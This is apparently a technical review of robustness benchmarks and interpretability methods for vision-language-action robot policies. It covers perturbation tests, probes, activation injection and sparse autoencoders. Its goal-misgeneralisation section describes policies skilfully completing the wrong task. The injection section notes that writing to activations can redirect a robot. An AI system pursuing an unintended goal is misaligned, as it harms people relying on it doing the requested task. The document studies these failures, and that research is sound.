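Δ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S².

The measure is zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀, which means each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. A negative value means the two changes together remove more successes than this.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.75% of rollouts with a new background and in 57.3% with a moved camera. If we use its standard success rate of 97.1% as s₀₀, the expected rate with both changes is 0.8575 × 0.573 / 0.971, or 50.6%. The observed rate was 37.7%. Δ is only about −0.016 because dividing by S² shrinks it, so the expected and observed rates are easier to interpret than Δ.

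The policy did worse than expected under all 15 pairs of changes that Fei and colleagues tested, and the p-value was below 0.05 for 12 of them. Some of the 12 are borderline and might not remain significant after correcting for the number of pairs tested. Even so, tests of single changes probably overstate how well this policy would perform when several conditions change at once.

### Moved objects and altered hardware

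Zhou and colleagues used LIBERO-PRO to test whether policies locate objects or return to memorized positions. They moved the target object and ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. The first two failed completely once the displacement passed 0.2 of the benchmark's distance units, and π0.5 failed at about 0.4. The arm often reached for the object's old position. When the researchers removed the object, the policy they filmed still closed its gripper on nothing.

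This looks inconsistent with the 70.4% that π0 achieved under layout changes in LIBERO-Plus. However, that category combines added objects, which π0 mostly ignored, with displaced targets, which hurt it much more. A category average can therefore hide a near-total failure. (A later section looks inside policies for the cause of this dependence on position.)

LIBERO-RIG keeps the task the same and changes the robot's hardware. Cui and colleagues tested nine models with eleven kinds of fault, including shifted cameras, miscalibrated movement directions, a wrong control rate and worn gripper pads. Each fault had five severity levels, defined in physical units. The table below shows pooled results for the eight models that ran all four suites. Its second column gives the severity scale for one fault, in which the external camera is moved around the workspace.

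| Level | Camera moved by | Pooled success, all faults | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 0° | 93.2% | 91.3–94.8% |
| 1 | 5° | 91.4% | 89.7–92.9% |
| 2 | 10° | 84.5% | 82.2–86.5% |
| 3 | 20° | 76.7% | 74.2–78.9% |
| 4 | 35° | 59.1% | 56.3–61.7% |
| 5 | 50° | 50.9% | 48.1–53.6% |

At level 3, success ranged from 44.8% with a moved camera to 93.1% with noise in the arm position reported to the policy. Running the robot at the wrong control rate, 5 commands per second instead of 20, lowered pooled success by 78 percentage points, although Cui and colleagues had predicted in writing that this fault would be mild. At the usual rate, the arm completes only about 17% of a commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the policies learn to command larger movements than they need. At the slower rate, the arm completes about 64% and overshoots.

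Models had very different weak points. X-VLA outputs target positions instead of small displacements, so it can correct a movement that went in the wrong direction. It scored 96.8% with miscalibrated directions, close to its normal 97.6%, but only 29.5% with a moved camera. A version of OpenVLA-OFT retrained on the LIBERO-Plus changes improved under changes to the external camera but hardly at all under other faults. (A later section covers retraining of this kind.)

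Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *LIBERO-MOR*, using 22 changes at three severities. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without changes, and average success rates with changes ranged from 40% to 63%. Covering part of the image reduced success the most, to about a third of its normal rate on average. Delaying commands reduced it to less than half. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded 95% of the time without changes, but averaged 57.4% and 49.7% with them.

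The two benchmarks gave conflicting results for noise in the robot's reported position. In LIBERO-RIG, noise in the reported arm position did no measurable harm. In LIBERO-MOR, noise in the reported position and orientation of the robot's hand reduced every model's success rate by about half or more, including those of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which appear in both studies. Chen and colleagues used more rotational noise, which may explain part of the difference, and their software for connecting models to the simulator may also matter. TBD-VLA's results are also odd, because it kept about 68% of its normal success rate at every level of motion blur. If blur caused the initial loss, stronger blur should normally have made it worse. Anyone who depends on a policy's tolerance of sensor noise should measure it on their own system.

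### Where newer models stand

Ma and colleagues (October 2026) trained ABot-M0, a policy that turns noisy action chunks into clean ones, on standard LIBERO demonstrations. It succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 standard rollouts (96.75%) and in 8,027 of the 10,030 changed tasks in LIBERO-Plus (80.03%), without any training on LIBERO-Plus. Success was about 95% under changed lighting and 94% with new backgrounds, but 66% with a changed camera and 61% with a changed starting pose. They ran each changed task only once, so the overall success rate is fairly precise, but the results don't show whether the policy would succeed again on a particular task.

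On the same 10,030 tasks, Fei and colleagues had measured 53.6% for π0 and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Other recent policies without LIBERO-Plus training range widely:

- *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, about two points above π0.5.
- *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7%, but only 58.1% under camera changes.
- *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1%.
- *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5%.
- *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 72.6%.
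- Leap-VLA, introduced above, scored 69.2%.

MachEmbodied-U0 scored slightly higher than ΔWAM on the standard tasks (99.0% versus 98.2%) but five points lower on the changed ones, so the standard scores would not have predicted this order. These are mostly developers' own results, often compared with baselines copied from other publications, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight.

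### Ignored instructions

Rewording the instruction seemed to hurt performance relatively little in LIBERO-Plus. Fei and colleagues suspected that the policies were not using the instruction, so they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank one. It did about as well as before on the Object suite, but much worse on the Long suite. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, such as butter instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the recorded rollouts show the arm putting the original object in the basket. Zhou and colleagues found that a string of random letters produced nearly the same movement as the real instruction.

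A high score for robustness to rewording can therefore mean that the policy does not depend on the words at all. Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all the models ignore language, but their own results are less uniform. After rewording, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on the Object suite but 53.2% on the Goal suite, where many tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. In LIBERO-MOR, adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction eliminated nearly all of the model's successes, which could not happen if it ignored the words. More plausibly, the model relies on the scene when the scene identifies the task, and interprets the instruction poorly when it does not.

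The blank and swapped instructions are cheap tests, and they belong in any evaluation of a policy that is supposed to follow commands.

### Failing at the task or doing the wrong one

A robot with a success rate of zero may fumble and achieve nothing, or it may skilfully complete the wrong task. The second failure can be more dangerous because it is harder to notice.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues described it in 2022 in agents trained by reinforcement learning. In their best-known example, an agent learned a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran competently to the end and often ran past the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward during training, so the agent had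 not been taught which goal was intended.

LIBERO creates a similar ambiguity. Since OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on the Object suite without an instruction, the scene alone must be enough to identify the target there. Fetching the named object and fetching the object usually requested in that scene therefore produce the same behavior throughout training, but swapping the instruction distinguishes them. A policy that fails after the swap may still be doing the old task, or it may have lost the skill, so a tester should score both the new task and the old one. If a policy completes the new task in 0 of 50 rollouts but the old task in 48, its skills are intact and it is doing the wrong task. If it completes the old task in only 2, it has lost the skill.

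The rollouts that Fei and colleagues describe fit the first pattern, so they show competent behaviour directed at the wrong object. They are weaker evidence that the policy has a goal. A system pursuing a goal should adjust its movements when its target moves, but several of these policies failed when the target object shifted, and some reached for its old position. Replaying a familiar movement explains these failures better than having the soup as a goal. A more direct test would swap the instruction and also move the old target. If the arm followed the old target to its new position, the case for a misdirected goal would be much stronger.

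A policy can follow a new instruction in these scenes. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in simulation, without robot demonstrations. The model looks at camera images, reasons in text and outputs the next pose of the robot's hand. On LIBERO-PRO's new tasks in familiar scenes, it succeeded in 57.4% of rollouts, while earlier work had measured 0.75% for π0.5, which learned from demonstrations. On the standard tasks, however, it succeeded in only 74.4%, compared with about 97% for π0.5. The two systems also differ in size, reasoning and how they issue commands, so the gap on new tasks cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

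### From simulation to a real robot

Simulators approximate contact, friction and camera images, and they usually apply one simple fault at a time, whereas a real fault can affect several parts of the system at once. In LIBERO-RIG, noise in the arm position reported to the policy was harmless. When Cui and colleagues added the same noise to the controller's estimate of the position, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96% to 47% at 2 centimetres of noise. A faulty position sensor on a real arm would affect both the policy and the controller, so Cui and colleagues say the problem is worse than their standard test shows.

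A benchmark average also does not predict how reliable a policy will be at a particular site. Cui and colleagues do not claim that their severity levels match the drift of real robots, and Chen and colleagues weight all 22 changes equally. An operator whose cameras get knocked every week needs different weights from one whose network delays commands. Most of these scores also measure only whether the policy finished the task, so a rollout that knocks over a glass can still count as a success.

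Checking whether a simulated test is valid requires running the same policies on real robots and comparing the results. The ranking of the policies should match, as should the drop in performance that each change causes. Tang and colleagues provide a small check of the ranking. In a simulator with an unfamiliar two-armed robot, their model before training succeeded in 10.7% of rollouts on a lifting task and 13.0% on a block-aligning task. After training on LIBERO alone, it reached 39.9% and 17.0%. On a different, real two-armed robot with similar tasks, the untrained model succeeded in none of 30 trials and the LIBERO-trained model in 23%. A version also trained on the two simulated tasks reached 60%.

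The real robot therefore agreed with the simulator about which of the first two models was better. It did not test whether a moved camera or a changed starting pose does as much damage in reality as in simulation. (Testing a policy inside a learned world model raises the same question, with the world model's own errors added, and a later section takes it up.)

Simulation is best used to find the changes that hurt a policy most, so that scarce robot time can go to testing those. Even then, real trials can confirm only large effects. Tang and colleagues' 60% success rate comes from 18 successes in 30 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from 42% to 75%. The interval would be wider if trials with the same object or scene tend to succeed or fail together.

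## Finding the cause of a failure by replacing activations

When a VLA reaches for the old position of an object that has moved, the policy may not have registered the new position, or it may have registered it and still acted on the old one. To tell these faults apart, researchers look at the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input. They usually find out what information the activations contain, then change them and see whether the behaviour changes. Unless noted otherwise, the policies in this section learned by imitation.

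### Reading information with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple predictor that learns to read one quantity from a layer's activations. One runs the policy, stores the activations h at each time step, and labels each step with the quantity of interest, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl. The policy's own weights stay fixed. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained probes of the form

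ŷ = σ(Wh + b),

where W and b are learned and σ squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1. Each output estimates the probability that one statement is true, for example that the bowl is on the plate.

Lu and colleagues recorded five successful OpenVLA rollouts on each of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Spatial suite and trained probes on all 33 hidden layers. They tested the probes on whole held-out rollouts, because neighbouring frames of one rollout are nearly identical. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers, both for relations between objects and for the robot's current sub-goal. They caution that the test was easy. Apart from two bowls, every object starts in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always puts a bowl on the plate. Accuracy is also a lenient measure because they kept every label that was true in 1% to 99% of frames, and a probe that always outputs "false" scores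 95% on a label that is true in 5% of frames.

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tried to decode the future. Their probes predicted how OpenVLA's embedding of the scene (the list of numbers that represents the camera image at the network's input) would change over the next K steps. Across the four LIBERO suites, the best probes explained 9% to 18% of the variation for K = 1 and 52% to 67% for K = 30. Probes on the activations beat probes on the current embedding alone, and Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model. (They describe its training as a form of reinforcement learning, but it was behaviour cloning.)

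There is a simpler explanation. To choose an action, the network has to compute where the arm will go next, and much of the change in the scene is the arm moving. Activations that contain the coming action would therefore predict the change better than the current image does, even if the network represented nothing about how the environment responds. A world model should also predict what would happen under actions the policy is not about to take. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, build this into their definition of a probe:

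future quantity ≈ ⟨λ(x), γ(u)⟩,

where λ(x) is the policy's internal representation in state x, u is any proposed action sequence, and the probe vector γ(u) changes with the proposal. Such a probe should give one height for a cup if the arm lifts it and another if the arm stays still. Jeong and colleagues prove that suitable representations exist under certain conditions on the dynamics, which does not guarantee that training produces one. On OpenVLA-OFT, they report that linear probes of this kind were competitive with much more flexible ones.

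### Encoded information and used information

A probe can perfectly read information that the policy does not use. Suppose one activation, v, holds the cup's position in the camera image, another, m, holds its usual position in the demonstrations, and the arm reaches for the position in m. If the cup moves 10 centimetres, a probe can read the new position exactly from v, but the arm still goes to the old one. Overwriting m would redirect the arm, but overwriting v would not. If the cup never moved in the recorded data, v and m would always agree, and no probe could distinguish them.

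*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether language models use a property that can be decoded from their activations by deleting the property and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. It found that high probe accuracy did not imply that the model used the property. Deletion can also do general damage to the model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, in two of three cases, deleting random directions hurt the main task more than one established targeted method did. A drop in performance after an edit is therefore informative only when compared with the drop from a random edit of similar size.

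### How activation injection works

Activation injection overwrites a policy's activations in one rollout with those recorded in another. It extends activation patching, a method from language-model research, from a single prediction to a whole rollout. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, applied it to five VLAs and to ACT, which takes no instructions, in a study of over 420,000 rollouts. The procedure has four steps:

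1. Run the policy successfully on a source task A and store the activations H_A(t, ℓ) at every time step t and chosen layer ℓ.
2. Start a different task B, with its own scene and instruction.
3. At every time step, overwrite the chosen layers: H_B(t, ℓ) ← H_A(t, ℓ).
4. Let the remaining layers compute the action, carry it out, and compare the movement with normal rollouts of A and B.

The main experiment on π0.5 replaced the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 positions of the action chunk. It left the activations for the images and the instruction unchanged.

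The experiment needs several controls. Running B without injection shows what the policy does normally. Injecting a recording of the same task in the same scene checks whether overwriting activations is enough to break the policy. With this injection, π0.5 succeeded in 75% to 91% of rollouts, depending on the suite, compared with 86% to 93% without injection. A third control injects random numbers scaled to the same overall size as the recorded activations.

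To score a rollout, Grant and colleagues compare action directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

Δ(t) = cos(injected action, action in A) − cos(injected action, action in B).

A step counts as an override if Δ is above 0.05 and as a tie if Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05. The headline override rate leaves out ties:

override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05).

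Ties matter a great deal for some policies. On X-VLA, 60% of the steps were ties. Its override rate is 99.8% without them, but only 39.5% if every step stays in the denominator and an override is any step with Δ > 0. (The formula counts steps, whereas the published sample sizes count rollouts.)

| Policy | Injected rollouts | Success on task B | Override rate, ties left out | Override rate, ties included |
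| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the last column compares the direction the hand moved instead of the commanded action, and covers somewhat fewer rollouts. Injection at the chosen point had no effect on ACT, so the ACT results provide no evidence either way.

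With random activations in π0.5, a forced choice between A and B gave A in 45.5% of 200 rollouts, which is close to chance, so the content of the recording matters. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 contains "coordinate-bound motor programs", stored movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that these explain why VLAs fail when objects move.

### Could it be playback?

The main experiment's result may have a more mundane explanation. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two, and no later layer can add information about the scene. If the recording replaces the final layer's entire output, the network must output the same velocities as in the source rollout, whatever the cameras show.

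The sampling rule for flow matching makes the consequence precise. In the source rollout, the action is the starting noise plus the sum of the small moves:

a_A = ε_A + Σ δ·v_A.

During injection, the policy starts from new noise ε_B but adds the recorded moves, so the result is

ε_B + Σ δ·v_A = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A).

Grant and colleagues derive the same offset in an appendix. When they also reused the source's starting noise in simulation, the output matched the recorded action exactly. With fresh noise, the error was 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, for an action of size 1.03. They used unmatched noise for their main simulated results, though its effect on direction probably averages out over a rollout.

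So injection at these layers amounts to playing back recorded actions. The injected policy doesn't respond to the new scene because the experiment prevents the scene from affecting the output, and this would happen even if the normal policy tracked objects perfectly. The hand can also reach the old coordinates without the policy having stored them, because π0.5's actions in LIBERO are displacements of the hand, and the same displacements from the same starting pose lead to the same place.

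Other results that seem to support stored programs are also consistent with playback. When Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations, injection overrode the task in all 54 rollouts at each size. Playback would give this result however much data the policy had seen. Shuffling the recorded time steps still gave override rates between 70% and 87%, so a high rate does not require the arm to follow the source path in order. By a separate measure of the whole path's shape, 87% of injected rollouts were closer to the source than to the destination, but on the long tasks, only 46% were.

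Grant and colleagues also blended recorded and live activations in 35 rollouts per setting. With 25% recorded activations, 4 rollouts followed the source task, and with 50%, 34 did. They interpret this as a graded bias on the trajectory, since a program that switched on only at full strength would have had no effect at 50%. Blending lets some live information through, but so late in the network that it reveals little about how the policy normally uses the scene.

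### The physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without injection, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 rollouts. They then instructed the robot to do one task while injecting activations recorded during another, this time reusing the starting noise.

| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to put a soft toy in a bowl | Put the toy in the bowl when told to stack blocks |
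| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random activations of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight rollouts that did not follow the recording to the end, the arm first reached for the toy and turned away only after failing to grasp it. Exact playback would not make the arm turn away before the recording ended, so playback may not explain every detail.

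They also moved the source object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded place and ran 50 injected rollouts. The arm went to the recorded position in all 50. According to the abstract, it grasped once and released there, picking up the wrong block if one was in the way. According to the appendix, the gripper closed on empty air or, if the blocks had been swapped, stacked them in the wrong colours.

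Without injection, the policy reached the object at its new position when given the source task's instruction. On this arm, then, the unmodified policy did use the object's current position, at least for a shift of this size. Grant and colleagues write that the locking to coordinates "belongs to the injected program". The experiment shows that anyone who can write to these activations can redirect the robot, but it doesn't identify why an unmodified policy fails when an object moves.

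### Differences between architectures

SmolVLA's 52.1% pools two experiments. Injecting into the action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting into the vision-language model gave 25.6%. Only the action-expert rate is comparable with π0.5's 99.6%. The lower rates on SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 may be evidence that their designs resist injection, but the pooling weakens the case for SmolVLA. Grant and colleagues attribute its lower rate to the way its action expert alternates between attending to the vision-language model and attending to the action tokens.

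The intervention on SmolVLA was also weaker than the one on π0.5, which replaced the whole output of a layer. SmolVLA's code made this impractical, so Grant and colleagues replaced only what one component of each layer adds to the running total. Information from the current run could still reach the output through the rest of that total, and this alone could lower the override rate.

GR00T N1.5's rate ranged from 86% on the Goal suite to 33% on the long tasks, and it was 57.0% under one scoring method and 6.7% under another. Comparing architectures fairly would require overwriting equivalent parts of each network and scoring all movements the same way.

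### Unnatural activations

Replacing activations can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose natural activations are pairs of numbers inside a circle of radius 1. Both (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are inside it, but copying the second coordinate of the second point into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, 1.27 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a setting of this kind, exhaustively patching single coordinates must eventually produce such points, and finds that they are common in practice.

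Grant and colleagues measured how far injected activations lay from those of other tasks, using a distance that accounts for the natural spread. At layer 16, the average distance was 46.9 for injected activations and 18.0 for natural ones. The random activations were at least as far away but did not produce the source task, so distance alone cannot explain the override.

A structured edit can still mislead in a way that random numbers don't. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed by activating a parallel pathway that is normally inactive, though other researchers dispute how often this happens. This is barely a concern for the last-layer injections on π0.5, because almost no network remains for the recording to disturb. It is a serious concern for edits in earlier layers, which are also more informative.

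### Empty instructions and a narrower edit

The instruction is a good way to test whether a policy uses the information it encodes. Grant and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy in all five VLAs. They then compared success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one.

| Policy | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
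| π0.5 | 92.6 → 5.8 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 91.0 → 31.6 | 86.4 → 56.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98 → 12 | 92 → 58 | 100 → 96 | – |
| X-VLA | 94 → 10 | 98 → 48 | 100 → 60 | 87.6 → 28 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97 → 0 | – | 93 → 70 | 83 → 67 |
| SmolVLA | – | – | 89.2 → 0 | – |

Removing the instruction reduces success most on the Goal suite, where the tasks share a scene, as rewording instructions did. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT encodes the instruction but hardly needs it. SmolVLA doesn't fit this pattern, since it failed in all 500 rollouts on a suite where the scene identifies the task. An empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, so failing when given one does not prove that a policy understood the words. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 rollouts.

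Grant and colleagues next gave π0.5 an empty instruction and injected recorded activations into its vision-language model. On the Goal suite, success rose from 6% to 80%. They take this as evidence that vision dominates, but they recorded the activations from runs with the correct instruction, so the activations may have carried the instruction as well.

In a narrower and more convincing experiment, researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 rollouts. They then overwrote the activations at the instruction's positions, in one layer of the vision-language model, with averages recorded under the real instruction. Success rose to 137 of 150, compared with 139 for the real instruction and 2 for an edit taken from another task. The policy still processed the images and computed all the later layers as usual, so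 it still had to find the object and steer the arm to it. This is good evidence that those activations carry the goal and that π0.5 uses them, but it does not show that the edit could override a competing instruction.

### A test for the moved object

The same approach could find the cause of a failure with moved objects. The first step is to find two object positions, P and Q, where the unmodified policy succeeds at P and fails at Q under the same instruction. A probe trained on many object positions and tested on new ones then shows whether the activations contain the position. If the probe can read the position from the image encoder's output but not from the action expert, the information is lost between the two.

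If the object's position is readable throughout, the next step is to put the object at P and inject, early in the network, only the image-related activations recorded with it at Q, and then to do the reverse. The policy is using those activations if the hand follows the injected position. If the hand still goes to P, the policy is relying on something else, perhaps the arm's starting pose. As a control, injecting activations from another rollout with the object in the same place should not change the movement. The tester should also play the recorded actions back directly. If injection only produces the same movement as this playback, it reveals nothing more about the policy.

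Replacing activations could settle a disagreement over why a fine-tuned π0.5 failed on hardware when objects moved. According to Grant and colleagues, Huang and colleagues observed this failure and blamed drift in the model's visual encoder. Grant and colleagues instead place the fault in the action pathway, arguing that information remains over 99% decodable. But the π0.5 accuracies they report at that level are for classifying prompts, so they don't show that the object's position can still be decoded. Even if it can, the policy might not use it.

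### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Some of the clearest causal tests come from game-playing agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes decoded, square by square, the route the agent would take and the routes it would push the boxes along. The researchers then edited the agent's activations to represent a worse route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by that route, and the results were consistent with the agent using the decoded plan. The new route did not come from a recorded rollout, so the edits could not have worked by replaying recorded behavior.

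*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes two related studies. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) decoded a Sokoban-playing network's actions about 50 steps ahead and changed its behaviour by editing its hidden state. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained on games against itself, encodes the best move several turns ahead and depends on this information in some positions.

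These networks choose among a few discrete moves in fully visible games, so it is much easier to define a plan and check whether the agent follows it. None of the three is a Decision Transformer or was trained inside a learned world model, and the six policies that Grant and colleagues studied were trained by imitation. So these results don't show whether fine-tuning a VLA on reward makes it rely more on an object's current position. Running the moved-object test on the same policy before and after fine-tuning would test this directly.

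## Finding internal features and steering behaviour with them

A linear probe can detect only what someone has labelled in advance, and activation injection replaces thousands of numbers at once without showing which of them mattered. Researchers therefore try to split a policy's activations into features, which are directions in activation space that ideally each represent one thing, such as a gripper closing. Steering changes a policy's behaviour without retraining by adding to or editing its activations, often along a feature's direction. All the manipulation policies in this section learned by imitation.

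### Training a sparse autoencoder

Interpreting a layer one coordinate at a time rarely works. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a policy represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several quantities and each quantity is spread over several coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo this mixing by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

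Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of them on five VLAs. For an activation h, the encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from what is left:

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b,

where each row of W is the direction of one feature and b is a learned offset. If four features score 3.0, 0.2, 1.1 and −0.5 and k is 2, then z is (3.0, 0, 1.1, 0), and ĥ is b plus 3.0 times one direction plus 1.1 times another. Training minimises

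‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32) · ‖(h − ĥ) − Wᵀz_dead‖².

The first term is the reconstruction error. Some features never reach the top k and would otherwise stop learning, so the second term trains the 512 strongest of these dead features to reproduce what the active ones missed. The policy's weights stay fixed, and the training uses no labels.

Training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing the layer, the dictionary size, the value of k and what counts as one activation. Grant and colleagues used k = 64 and a dictionary with four or eight times as many features as the layer has coordinates, and they normally treated each token as a separate activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used k = 100. They used only as many features as coordinates, 2,048 for the vision-language model inside π0.5, because larger dictionaries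 left many features dead. They also averaged all the tokens of a time step into one activation. Storing one layer's tokens separately for 2,000 episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes.

The choice of layer affects how easy features are to interpret and how much they can change behaviour. In π0.5, Swann and colleagues found that features in the first layer of the vision-language model mostly followed the image input, while layers 5 and 11 gave the most interpretable features. Features in the action expert followed the phases of a movement. When they added random feature directions to each layer in turn, the robot's hand moved most for the early layers of the action expert and not at all for the output of the vision-language model's last layer. This is probably because the action expert uses quantities that each vision-language layer computes from its input, so it never uses the last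 layer's output. A feature found in that output could therefore be easy to interpret but unable to influence the action.

### Labelling a feature

Swann and colleagues label features by when they are active. They plot a feature's activations over one episode (a recorded demonstration) beside the camera images, look for bursts that coincide with an event, and check whether the same event accompanies the feature's strongest activations in other episodes. Feature 1129 in layer 5, for example, activates when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it activates twice in a one-object task and four times in a two-object task. They judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features from π0.5 and OpenVLA to be interpretable.

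Grant and colleagues start from a concept, such as "open", and look for features that match it:

score = d × (share of samples in which the feature is among the top k),

where d is the difference in the feature's average activation between tasks with and without the concept, in standard deviations. A feature with d = 2 that is active in 10% of samples scores 0.2, and one with d = 0.8 that is active in 90% scores 0.72.

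Both labels are based on correlation, so the next step is to run the policy without the feature. Across the five VLAs, removing a single feature left success unchanged in 28% (SmolVLA) to 92% (OpenVLA-OFT) of concept-task pairs. Either the policy did not use those features, or other features carried the same information. In the action expert of π0.5, at least 40% of removals in most layers cut success by 50 percentage points or more. Such a drop shows that the policy depended on something in that direction, but it doesn't confirm the label, because removing almost anything important makes a robot fail. A label is more convincing if it predicts specifically how behaviour will change.

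### General and memorised features

A feature can be interpretable and still respond to only one kitchen. To separate such features from general ones, Swann and colleagues compute four measures:

- **Episode coverage (c)** is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active.
- **Onset count (o)** is how often the feature switches on, averaged over the episodes in which it is active.
- **Relative run length (r)** is the length of an unbroken active stretch as a share of the episode.
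- **Mean magnitude (a)** is the feature's average activation while it is active.

They labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand and fitted a classifier to them. For policies trained on LIBERO, it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. The table applies it to three invented features in four episodes of ten steps each, with a = 0.1 throughout.

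| Feature | Active steps in episodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Coverage | Onset count | Run length | P(general) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp and release | 3–4, 8–9; 2–3, 7–8; 4–5, 8–9; none | 0.75 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| One scene | 2–10; none; none; none | 0.25 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Starting pose | 1–2 in every episode | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.37 |

The classifier rates the starting-pose feature as memorised even though it is active in every episode. When the onset count is 1, even full coverage cannot raise the probability above one half unless the magnitude is far larger than in this example. Swann and colleagues found a real example in feature 1939, which is active at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes regardless of the task. They acknowledge that their method undercounts general features.

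The classifier rated nearly all the features as memorised. Swann and colleagues analysed 2,000 episodes from DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot demonstrations.

| Policy and data | Features, all layers studied | General | Memorised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal suite | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

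(The π0.5 rows cover four layers of its vision-language model.)

Swann and colleagues read the table as a clear trend in which larger and more diverse training data produce more general features. The evidence is weaker than that. The step from the Goal suite to all of LIBERO also changes the policy from OpenVLA to π0.5. The step from LIBERO to DROID changes the classifier, because they fitted a separate one to DROID:

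P(general) = σ(−1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04r).

Feature 1939 has o = 1.00, c = 0.732, a = 0.037 and r = 0.127. The LIBERO classifier gives it a probability of 0.27, and the DROID classifier would give it 0.64, so the change of formula could explain some of the fourfold rise in the share of general features. But coverage is harder to achieve on DROID, where 2,000 episodes contain 1,545 different instructions, and this biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Applying one fixed rule to both datasets would help show how much of the rise comes from the formula.

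A comparison within DROID avoids both problems but shows only small differences. The median P(general) in layer 5 fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 for a version trained with knowledge insulation, which protects the pretrained backbone during fine-tuning.

Calling these features "memorised" also goes beyond what the measures can show. Since neighbouring frames are so alike and most of the tokens in the average come from images, an autoencoder can easily lower its error by using a feature to represent one scene's appearance. A policy that generalised well might still contain many such features. He and colleagues had stronger evidence of memorisation in their small diffusion policy, because they compared its movements with the demonstrations. Linking these features to memorised behaviour would require showing that the robot copies a demonstrated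 path when one of them is active and stops copying it when that feature is removed.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses the four measures and further divides general features into reactive and predictive ones. Reactive features describe the current observation or phase, such as lifting, while predictive features give evidence of what comes next, for instance by activating before a phase begins. The distinction is useful for policies that also generate images of the future, though an early activation may just reflect an action the policy has already chosen.

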